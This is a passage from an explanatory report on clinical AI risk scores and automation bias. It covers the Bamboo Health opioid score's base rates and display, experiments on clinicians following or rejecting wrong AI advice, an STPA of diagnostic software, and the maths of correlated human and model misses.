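The model's output still does not show whether this patient will be safer with the prescription or without it, which is what the doctor wants to know. This is because the model was trained to use prescriptions to distinguish people who died from people who lived, and never compares what happens to similar patients who get the drug and who don't. Prescriptions have also become less closely tied to the deaths it predicts. Bamboo Health writes that illegal opioids, which the state databases do not record, have become a much larger cause of death since it built the model.

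### How far a high score should change a belief

Three quantities describe how well a yes-or-no warning works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the warning flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is the quantity a doctor needs when a flag appears.

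Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among everyone scored. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction counts the correct flags, and the bottom counts all flags.

Jatho and colleagues cite figures from the economist Angela Kilby, who built a model from the same kinds of data and inputs as the commercial scores. They do not describe the vendor's own score. Among the 1 per cent of patients whom her model scored highest, 11 per cent were true positives, and these made up 37 per cent of all true positives. For 100,000 patients, that works out as follows:

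| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 1% of scores | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 187 | 98,813 | 99,000 |
| Total | 297 | 99,703 | 100,000 |

The base rate is about 0.3 per cent. A patient in the top group is 37 times as likely to have the outcome as the average patient, and the specificity is above 99 per cent. Yet 89 per cent of flagged patients do not have the outcome, and the model misses 63 per cent of the patients who do.

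Jatho and colleagues call these error rates prohibitively high, but whether they are depends on what happens after the flag. About eight unnecessary conversations for each useful one may be worthwhile if the doctor asks a few more questions and offers naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. But if the pharmacist refuses the prescription, about eight people in pain go without treatment for each one who was at risk.

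The doctor's own suspicion should count too. In Kilby's figures, a flag multiplies the odds of a problem by about 41. If the doctor already thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a problem, a flag should raise that to about 80 per cent. The calculation works only if the suspicion comes from evidence the model hasn't used. A doctor who is suspicious because the patient has been to four pharmacies would be counting the same evidence twice.

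Bamboo Health's 2023 manual gives far better figures, with a sensitivity of 57 per cent, a specificity of 81 per cent and a positive predictive value of 75 per cent. By Bayes' rule, these three numbers are consistent only if about half the people in the test had died of an overdose. The positive predictive value would be much lower among a doctor's actual patients, because far fewer of them die of an overdose.

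When an outcome is rare, researchers often build a sample in which it is more common. Heo, Lee and Ah (2022), in *Development and validation of a risk-score model for opioid overdose*, found 866 overdoses among 1,752,380 Korean patients, or about one in 2,000. They selected four other patients for each overdose, which made the rate in their sample one in five. This method is fine for finding risk factors, but the predictive value from such a sample should not be applied in the clinic, where overdoses are much rarer.

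The base rate may also explain the low precision found in the newest study of the score. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from its published inputs, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. None of their models, including several far more complex than the original, had a precision above 32 per cent, and some were as low as 1 per cent. They suggest that undisclosed inputs, undocumented processing or a flaw in how Bamboo Health assembled its training data could account for the gap between their models and the original. They also warn that their models predicted outcomes other than overdose death. In the California data, they had to use the start of addiction treatment as a stand-in for addiction.

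About 1 per cent of patients had the outcome in the California data, and about 11 per cent in the claims data. With Bamboo Health's sensitivity and specificity, Bayes' rule gives a positive predictive value of 3 per cent at the lower rate and 27 per cent at the higher. Both values fall inside the range that Wang and colleagues found, so the difference in outcome rates could explain the gap without any other cause. The low positive predictive value alone is therefore poor evidence against the vendor's model, though this doesn't show that the model is sound, since the outcomes were different.

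Bamboo Health tested the score on about 400 patients who died of overdoses and 32,000 others from a second state, between 2017 and 2023. At the threshold used, sensitivity was 63 per cent and specificity 41 per cent. Picking 63 per cent of patients at random would have given the same sensitivity and a specificity of 37 per cent, so the score did barely better than chance at that threshold.

The score does somewhat better in independent studies. Bamboo Health publicised one that recruited 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and one of its leaders called the score a useful initial screening tool. McElfresh and colleagues reviewed three public studies from that region and judged the score somewhat predictive, about as good as simple warning signs. They also found that nobody had tested whether showing it to clinicians improves patients' outcomes.

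### Thresholds, missing data, drift and display

The choice of threshold changes what a warning means. Bamboo Health published the number of deaths in each band of scores in its training data, which makes it possible to work out the effect:

| Flag everyone who scores at least | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 37% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 47% | 86% | 3.3% |
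| 400 | 29% | 95% | 5.6% |
| 600 | 7% | 99.4% | 11% |

The predictive values would be different in a clinic, because they were calculated from a sample in which Bamboo Health chose to include one death for every hundred other patients, but the pattern would be the same. A pharmacist who uses a threshold of 600 gets few flags, and even at that threshold most of them are wrong. The absence of a flag tells the pharmacist almost nothing, because more than half the people who died had scored below 300. In this sample, patients with scores that low had about a 0.6 per cent chance of death, compared with 1 per cent for all patients.

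Missing data can have a similar effect if the display hides it. The Overdose Risk Score does not appear when any of its nine inputs is unavailable. In the notional system of Jatho and colleagues, a missing score defaults to zero, which they list as unsafe for a patient susceptible to addiction. Showing no score is the better design, because a doctor could easily take zero to mean that the patient has never had these drugs.

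Neither design helps with facts that were never in the database. Bamboo Health says the score leaves out things that affect the risk, including mental illness, lung disease and earlier overdoses. Wang and colleagues add that methadone from specialised addiction clinics may not be recorded in the state databases. The score looks equally complete with or without these facts, so the doctor has to know that they are missing.

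If a model gives a probability, the doctor also needs it to be calibrated, meaning that about 10 in 100 of the patients given a 10 per cent risk have the outcome. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles everybody's risk. Calibration can also drift as the world changes, even if the software stays the same.

The opioid score gives no probability, but its bands show how the meaning of a score can drift. In the 2013–16 training data, the odds of an overdose death for patients who scored from 400 to 499 were 7.5 times those of patients who scored below 200. In the 2017–23 test, they were 1.6 times as high, with an uncertainty range that included no difference. Some of the change may come from testing in a different state or from the small number of deaths in the test. But Bamboo Health reports that the share of the dead who had received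 medicines for addiction rose from 7 to 23 per cent between the two samples. Such a change would distort the scores of a model that counts those medicines as opioid doses.

The way a model's output is displayed affects what a doctor can infer from it, even if the model is perfect. A Narx Score looks like one number from 000 to 999, but the first two digits rank the patient's exposure and the last digit counts the active prescriptions. A change from 500 to 504 means that the patient has four more active prescriptions and the same rank. Fewer than one patient in twenty scores 500 or higher, though a doctor might guess from the scale that 500 is average.

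Many hospitals show these scores in the patient header or next to the vital signs, which the manual mentions without objection. A reader who sees a score between the pulse and the temperature will probably assume it is the same kind of measurement. The manual says that doctors must always look at the prescriptions behind a score, because very different patterns of use can produce the same one, but the three-digit score appears in the header without this warning.

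McElfresh and colleagues describe the dashboard for STORM, the Veterans Health Administration's own opioid model. It shows the risk as a percentage, along with the factors behind it and measures the doctor might consider. A percentage is easier to interpret, but it can become less accurate over time, and when the paper was written, the newest data behind STORM came from 2014–15.

### What the display should state

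In STPA, the loss scenarios lead to requirements. Those above suggest that a display of an opioid score, or of any similar forecast, should meet at least these:

- It states the target in words the clinician would use, such as "resemblance to the prescription records of people who died of an accidental overdose", and adds that the score does not estimate the effect of giving or refusing the drug.
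- It names the population and the years that the model learned from, and marks a patient who falls outside them.
- It shows the date of the newest and oldest data in the score, separately from the date of the model's last validation.
- It gives the predictive value as a count at the local base rate, for example "of 100 patients with this score, about 11 have the outcome", and says how many cases fall below the threshold.
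- It leaves the score blank when an input is missing and says which one, and it never replaces a missing score with zero.
- It lists the inputs that contributed most, so that a doctor can see that the 17 prescribers all work at one clinic, or that the opioid is a treatment for addiction.

A row of vital signs has no room for all this. If a hospital cannot fit the explanation next to the number, it may be safer to move the number from that row to the prescription record, where the doctor can see what it was based on.

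## How advice changes what the human believes

Even with a well-designed display, the reader has to draw a conclusion from it. When a model that has analysed a photograph of a mole reports "probably melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, the doctor examining the mole has to notice the message, understand what it refers to, weigh it against what they can see and what the patient tells them, and accept or reject it. The advice can mislead the doctor at any of these steps, which follow much the same order as Montes's questions about a human controller.

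In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two errors that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice without checking it or despite contradictory information. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the system did not report it. People can also under-rely on a system by rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Five radiology societies call this "algorithmic aversion" in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

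An analyst can write each error as a loss scenario that states what the doctor believes and why:

| Error | Loss scenario | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The doctor believes the mole is a melanoma because the model reported one, and takes a slightly uneven edge as confirmation | Orders needless surgery |
| Omission | The doctor believes the patient's skin is clear because the model marked nothing, and so looks only briefly at the back | Sends home a patient with melanoma |
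| Under-reliance | The doctor believes the mole is harmless because it looked harmless at first sight and the model's last few warnings were false | Sends home a patient with melanoma, despite a correct warning |

An error of commission, in which the doctor follows wrong advice, can also lead to missed treatment. If the model labels a melanoma harmless and the doctor agrees, the unsafe control action is not providing surgery.

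### Automated aids in simulated flight

Psychologists studied these errors in cockpits before they studied them in clinics. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of highly computerised aircraft to fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of both omission and commission.

That design cannot show whether a pilot would have missed the same problem without the automation. Skitka therefore gave an automated aid to only half of 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over the eight flights, the student had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. The aid announced most of these events and gave instructions for them, but it did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong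 but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses would make it 59.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

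The aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events where it gave correct instructions, aided students responded correctly to 83 and unaided students to 72. Over all 100 events, aided students averaged about 89 correct responses and unaided students about 84. Someone who looked only at those totals would recommend the aid and might miss that it had produced a kind of error that rarely occurred without it.

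The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but the students' average estimate was 81 per cent, so an exaggerated opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. However, within the aided group, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more. Even so, a student could know the aid was fallible and still believe the message on the screen. In STPA terms, the student's model of the automation was roughly right, or even too pessimistic, while their model of the gauges was wrong.

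Skitka offers two explanations for errors of commission. People may act without looking for other evidence, or they may see it and discount it. The difference matters for design because a larger gauge might help someone who has not looked at it but will do little for someone who has looked and trusts the aid more.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. Radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image is, after seeing a category they believed came from a new AI system. The system did not exist, and the researchers chose the suggested categories themselves.

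Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
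| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice would not see who was most likely to follow wrong advice.

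This comparison of correct and wrong advice does not show how much of the gap comes from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice harming. A radiologist working alone might have scored somewhere between the two figures. Wrong suggestions were also common, at 30 per cent after the first ten. It is hard to know which way this biases the result, because frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, while a system that is almost always right might earn even more trust.

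AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also fixed their gaze less often and for less time in those cases. At least some of the harm therefore seems to occur before they weigh the evidence, because a radiologist who has barely looked at a region has little evidence to set against the advice.

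Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings from inexperienced readers fell from 63 per cent without AI to 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings (three readers, ten scans each), which is too small a sample to show that experts are immune, but the result fits the idea that experts have a firmer belief of their own to compare with the advice.

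People who judge a case correctly may still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, trainee radiologists rated images and then chose what to do next for the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee had rated the image correctly, the trainee still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases. Trainees gave a wrong rating but chose the right plan in 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

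The advice in those cases seems to have influenced the control algorithm without changing the trainee's belief about the image. A trainee might think, "this looks benign to me, but I would rather not be the one who ignored the warning." An analyst who writes only scenarios about false beliefs would miss this case. It needs a separate scenario in which the doctor believes the image is benign but orders a biopsy because of the AI's estimate.

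### Physicians advised by language models

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in fluent prose and can answer questions about it. They also make experiments easy to run, because researchers can edit an answer and keep everything else the same.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

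Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Both groups received correct advice on three cases, so if they performed equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows the effect of errors in the advice but not whether physicians would do better without any advice.

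In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both the help and the harm from a model's advice. They built CORA, a language model system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

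The published counts and rates are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians adopted the right answer in 64 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 65 per cent of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. They were therefore not simply copying CORA, and Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

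In this study, physicians lost more correct answers to under-reliance than to automation bias. They failed to adopt a correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one 17 times. CORA was right in about 87 per cent of the decisions, so a physician who always copied it would have scored higher than the assisted physicians did. Copying would still be a poor policy in a clinic, because a real patient may have a symptom that nobody entered, whereas these examination questions contained everything CORA needed.

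The table also shows why different experiments can reach opposite conclusions about whether advice helps. Leaving aside cases where the two agree at the start, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the adviser is right × adoption rate) − (share of cases where only the human is right × surrender rate)

The adoption rate is how often people accept correct advice that contradicts them, and the surrender rate is how often they give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Only CORA was right in 23.2% of cases, and only the physician was right in 6.5%. With an adoption rate of 0.64 and a surrender rate of 0.35, the expected gain in accuracy is 23.2 × 0.64 − 6.5 × 0.35, or about 12.6 points. The measured gain was 11.8 because physicians also abandoned six correct answers that matched CORA's. At the same two rates, advice would lower accuracy if cases where only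 the human was right were more than about 1.8 times as common as cases where only the adviser was right.

Experimenters who plant errors in half the cases push their results towards harm, and real systems may be wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read the same cases with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 were correct where the same pathologist had been wrong without it, and the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120. Even if every wrong prediction had spoiled a correct diagnosis, the corrections would have outnumbered the spoiled diagnoses by almost four to one. Analysts still need to consider cases where wrong advice spoils a correct diagnosis, because an average gain doesn't help the patients who are harmed.

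*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that also found both effects. Wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI, while correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can increase tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less.

Under-reliance may explain why access to a language model did little to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in an early study. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and gave others only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the difference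 was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians' answers missed much of what it could have contributed. They may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked poor questions and never received it, and an analyst would treat these as different loss scenarios.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a later trial by Goh's team in which GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores on decisions about patient care, though the physicians took longer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted wrong outputs from a reasoning model without outside tools at a rate of 27.4 per cent and distrusted correct ones at a rate of 52.9 per cent. These rates come from the physicians' ratings of the outputs, not from decisions about patients.

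Almost all this evidence comes from written cases or simulations, where mistakes hurt nobody. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which the paper presents as compelling evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence against automation bias, which would appear in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong. A comparison of all the notes could easily miss those cases.

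### An STPA of computer-aided diagnosis

Hagiwara and colleagues included both over-reliance and under-reliance in an STPA of computer-aided diagnosis, in which software analyses a medical image and suggests what disease it shows. They left out data quality and algorithm failures so they could focus on what happens between the clinician and the system.

The analysis lists four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, loss of the clinician's trust in the system, and inaccurate diagnoses. It also lists five hazards: the clinician's over-reliance on the system, the clinician's aversion to algorithms, inconsistent or unclear explanations, communication breakdowns, and a mismatch between the clinician's understanding and the system's output.

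Hagiwara and colleagues examine five control actions in a structure made up of a clinician, a diagnostic system, and a module within the system that explains the diagnosis. The system gives a diagnosis, the module explains it, and the clinician asks for clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. From these they derive 12 unsafe control actions. For example, the system may give a wrong or misleading diagnosis, or the module's explanation may be incomplete or unclear. The clinician may fail to review the output properly, rely on it without checking the reasoning, or disregard it.

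They trace these actions to 22 loss scenarios, which they group under limits of the algorithm, limits of the computer system, gaps in the interface, and the clinician's trust. For example, an explanation may be technically correct but fit so badly with how the clinician thinks about the disease that they misread it. Hagiwara and colleagues concentrate on the interface and on trust, and turn the results into six guidelines, which they built into a prototype:

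| Guideline | Feature of the prototype |
|---|---|
| Make explanations clear and easy to interpret | Structured panels, and a summary written by a language model |
| Show the system's status and reliability | Progress indicators and a confidence score |
| Provide explanations on demand | Buttons and questions for more detail |
| Encourage calibrated trust and reflection | Reminders to verify, and prompts to reflect |
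| Keep different explanations consistent, and point out conflicts | A score for agreement between explanations |
| Limit mental effort | A simple layout that includes the patient's details |

The analysis is useful because a designer can trace each feature back to something that might go wrong. These links cover 11 of the 12 unsafe control actions. The analysis also gives rejecting good advice the same weight as accepting bad advice, which a search for automation bias alone would not do.

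Its first step is weaker because it names "the clinician relies too heavily" as the hazard. That phrase describes a person's state of mind rather than a state of the whole system, such as "a patient with melanoma goes untreated". An engineer can't build or test anything from the matching constraint, that the clinician must not rely too heavily. The constraint also doesn't define how much reliance is too much, and the same trust can lead to a correct diagnosis on one image and a missed cancer on the next. If the hazard is instead the untreated melanoma, over-reliance becomes one explanation for it, and the analyst can ask what on the screen led the clinician to trust the output.

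Hagiwara and colleagues proposed that clinicians should take more care when two methods of explaining a diagnosis disagree. They tested this idea on 40 skin images showing ordinary moles or melanomas, using AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to make the diagnoses.

Two of the methods produce heat maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the diagnosis. Hagiwara and colleagues measured the overlap between the two maps by dividing the area that both highlighted by the area that either highlighted, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical maps. The mean overlap was 0.13. The other two methods score how much each of a set of named visual concepts contributed to the diagnosis. The mean similarity between their scores was 0.70, where 1 means that both methods gave the concepts the same relative importance, but the similarity varied a great deal from image to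 image.

The paper treats agreement of 0.4 or less as a warning sign, but mean agreement for the heat maps is only 0.13, so the warning would almost always appear. Given the reported variance of 0.01, more than four-fifths of the images must have scored below 0.4, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the paper's worked example, the system is highly confident that an unusual mole is a melanoma, and a heat-map agreement of 0.363 is supposed to make the clinician look again. Yet 0.363 is unusually good agreement for this set of images, nearly three times the average.

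High agreement between the two explanations would not be independent evidence that the diagnosis is right, because both describe the same network. If the network had learned to associate a surgeon's pen mark with melanoma, two heat maps could both highlight the mark and agree perfectly. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that disagreement does not mean the diagnosis is wrong. They do not report whether the network made more mistakes on images with low agreement, which a designer would want to know before showing anyone the score.

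No clinician used the prototype in the study, so the effect of the six guidelines on what doctors believe is untested. Hagiwara and colleagues warn that a doctor might rely on the short summary without opening the explanations behind it.

### Remedies tested in trials

Explanations are the most popular of these remedies, on the theory that a doctor who can see the reasoning will notice when it is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Two cases without AI established each clinician's baseline. Systematically biased AI advice lowered accuracy, and *AI Consilium*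 reports that visual explanations did not remove this harm.

Written explanations can persuade people even when they are unsound. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

Citations might seem safer, because the doctor can read the source. Before changing their answers, Chanda and colleagues' physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer:

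| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they did not. In the exceptions, the cited passage concerned the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. This looked like independent confirmation, and physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

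Those 23 decisions are a small sample, and nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. Physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Chanda and colleagues propose resolving this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them.

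A confidence display is meant to help doctors see which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a second trial by Qazi's team, comes closest to testing this directly. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Unlike the first trial, this one compared advice alone with advice accompanied by a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a red, amber or green signal. The researchers calculated the case ratings from the average of three language models from different families.

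Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot show which addition produced the improvement. The rating differs from an ordinary confidence score because it draws on several models, not just on the adviser's assessment of itself. It may work less well outside the experiment. Other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has inserted, but they are trained on much the same texts as ChatGPT and may share the mistakes it makes on its own.

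A model can also withhold its output when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a benefit on average but an increase in false negatives, or missed cases. A designer should therefore check how doctors interpret a missing output. In the mole example, an empty box could mean "no result, low confidence" or "nothing found", which call for very different levels of care.

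Training has mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones. Those who were told that they must check followed 3.31. A third group, whose training described errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the training helped students catch more of the events the aid missed.

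That difference makes sense in terms of the control loop, because a wrong instruction gives the student a cue to remember the training and a missing announcement does not. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect them from the errors.

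Prompts to think had no measurable effect in Skitka's experiment. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and they made as many errors as the others. Working in pairs did not help either, though the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Because "Verify" appeared with both right and wrong instructions, it did not show which ones needed checking. The coloured signal in Qazi's second trial changed from case to case, which may be why it worked better.

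A stronger kind of prompt makes the doctor commit to an answer before the advice appears. All of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no group that saw it first.

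## When advice takes the place of independent feedback

A doctor who answers before the model's advice appears has formed at least one opinion without it. Hospitals depend on such opinions because they use the doctor and the model as checks on each other's errors. Each can catch what the other misses only if they get information about the patient in different ways. The doctor therefore needs independent feedback, meaning information that does not pass through the model or share its errors. On the ward with the deterioration alert, this could be the patient's colour, a nurse's worry, or a blood pressure the doctor has just taken.

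The control structure does not show whether anyone still uses these channels, or whether two of them start from the same measurement, so an analyst has to ask about both in step 4.

### How two checks become one

People can lose independent feedback because they stop looking at it. A doctor with forty patients and a reliable alert may examine only the patients it flags, even though the diagram still includes the bedside examination. The radiologists who looked less at mammograms when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer were losing the same kind of feedback.

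A doctor may also check the model's estimate carefully but look only at the data the model used. This check can reveal an error in the model's calculation but not in the data. Suppose a nurse enters one patient's blood pressure in another patient's record. The model estimates a low risk from that record, and the doctor opens the same record, finds a normal pressure, and agrees with the model because of the nurse's error.

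A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, antibiotics, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. These orders go into the patient's record. If a model that predicts sepsis uses them as inputs, its score rises and the doctor receives an alert. The alert seems to confirm the doctor's suspicion but only repeats it.

Adding another person may not help if that person has already seen the advice. For example, a hospital might ask a senior doctor to review every decision not to transfer a patient to intensive care. If the risk score is at the top of the page, the senior doctor starts from the same number as the junior doctor. The diagram then contains a model and two doctors, but a single wrong score can mislead both doctors.

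### The chance that both miss

Suppose the doctor misses 20 per cent of deteriorating patients, the model misses 10 per cent, and a patient comes to harm only if both miss. If the misses are independent, a deteriorating patient's chance of harm is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent, which is why a human check looks so valuable.

If the misses are not independent, the calculation needs another term, the covariance. With *p* for the doctor's miss rate, *q* for the model's and *r* for the correlation between their misses:

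chance that both miss = *p* × *q* + *r* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)]

For these miss rates, the square root is √(0.16 × 0.09), or 0.12. A correlation of one third therefore adds 4 percentage points, and the chance that both miss rises from 2 to 6 per cent. In a group of 1,000 deteriorating patients, the model misses 100, and the correlation determines how many of those the doctor catches:

| Correlation | Patients missed by both | Model's misses that the doctor catches |
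|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 40 |
| 2/3 | 100 | 0 |

Two thirds is the highest correlation possible here, because the number of patients missed by both the doctor and the model cannot exceed the number missed by the model. The doctor in the bottom row still catches 80 per cent of deteriorating patients, as in the top row. A hospital that audited the doctor and the model separately would find nothing wrong, even though the doctor no longer caught any of the patients the model missed.

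In Skitka's flight experiment, students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent.

Misses can be correlated even if the doctor and the model never influence each other, because some patients are hard for both. Suppose that one patient in five is a hard case. The doctor misses 60 per cent of hard cases and 10 per cent of easy ones, the model misses 40 per cent and 2.5 per cent, and within each group their misses are independent. The overall miss rates are still 20 per cent for the doctor and 10 per cent for the model, but the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 5 per cent. A hospital that keeps its doctors and its model completely separate should therefore not assume that both will miss only 2 per cent of cases, the product of the overall rates.

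The formula also affects which model a hospital should buy. A model that misses 15 per cent of patients, independently of the doctor, leaves 3 per cent missed by both. A model that misses only 10 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of one third with the doctor's, leaves 6 per cent. The less accurate model is the better choice here, though a hospital that compared only accuracy would choose the other. If a model that misses 10 per cent is good at the cases doctors find hard, the correlation can be negative, and both then miss fewer than 2 per cent.

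All these figures are for a policy where staff act whenever either the doctor or the model raises a concern. Under that policy, the false alarms from the two also mostly add up.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also make a doctor too confident. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called its likelihood ratio. For two pieces of evidence:

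final odds = starting odds × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose a patient has a 5 per cent chance of sepsis, or odds of 1 to 19. A nurse says the patient looks grey, a remark that is four times as likely if the patient has sepsis. The odds become 4 to 19, or 17 per cent, and the doctor orders a lactate test. Ten minutes later the model raises an alert. Alerts on this ward are also four times as likely for patients with sepsis, so the doctor multiplies the odds by four again and gets 46 per cent.

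If the model raised the alert only because of the lactate order, the alert added nothing to the nurse's remark, so the second ratio should have been 1 and the chance of sepsis is still 17 per cent. If the model also used a falling blood pressure that the doctor had not noticed, the right ratio is higher than 1, but the doctor cannot work it out from an alert that shows only a score. A display with the message "score rose after lactate order at 10:40" would at least show where the rise came from.

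### The Epic sepsis model

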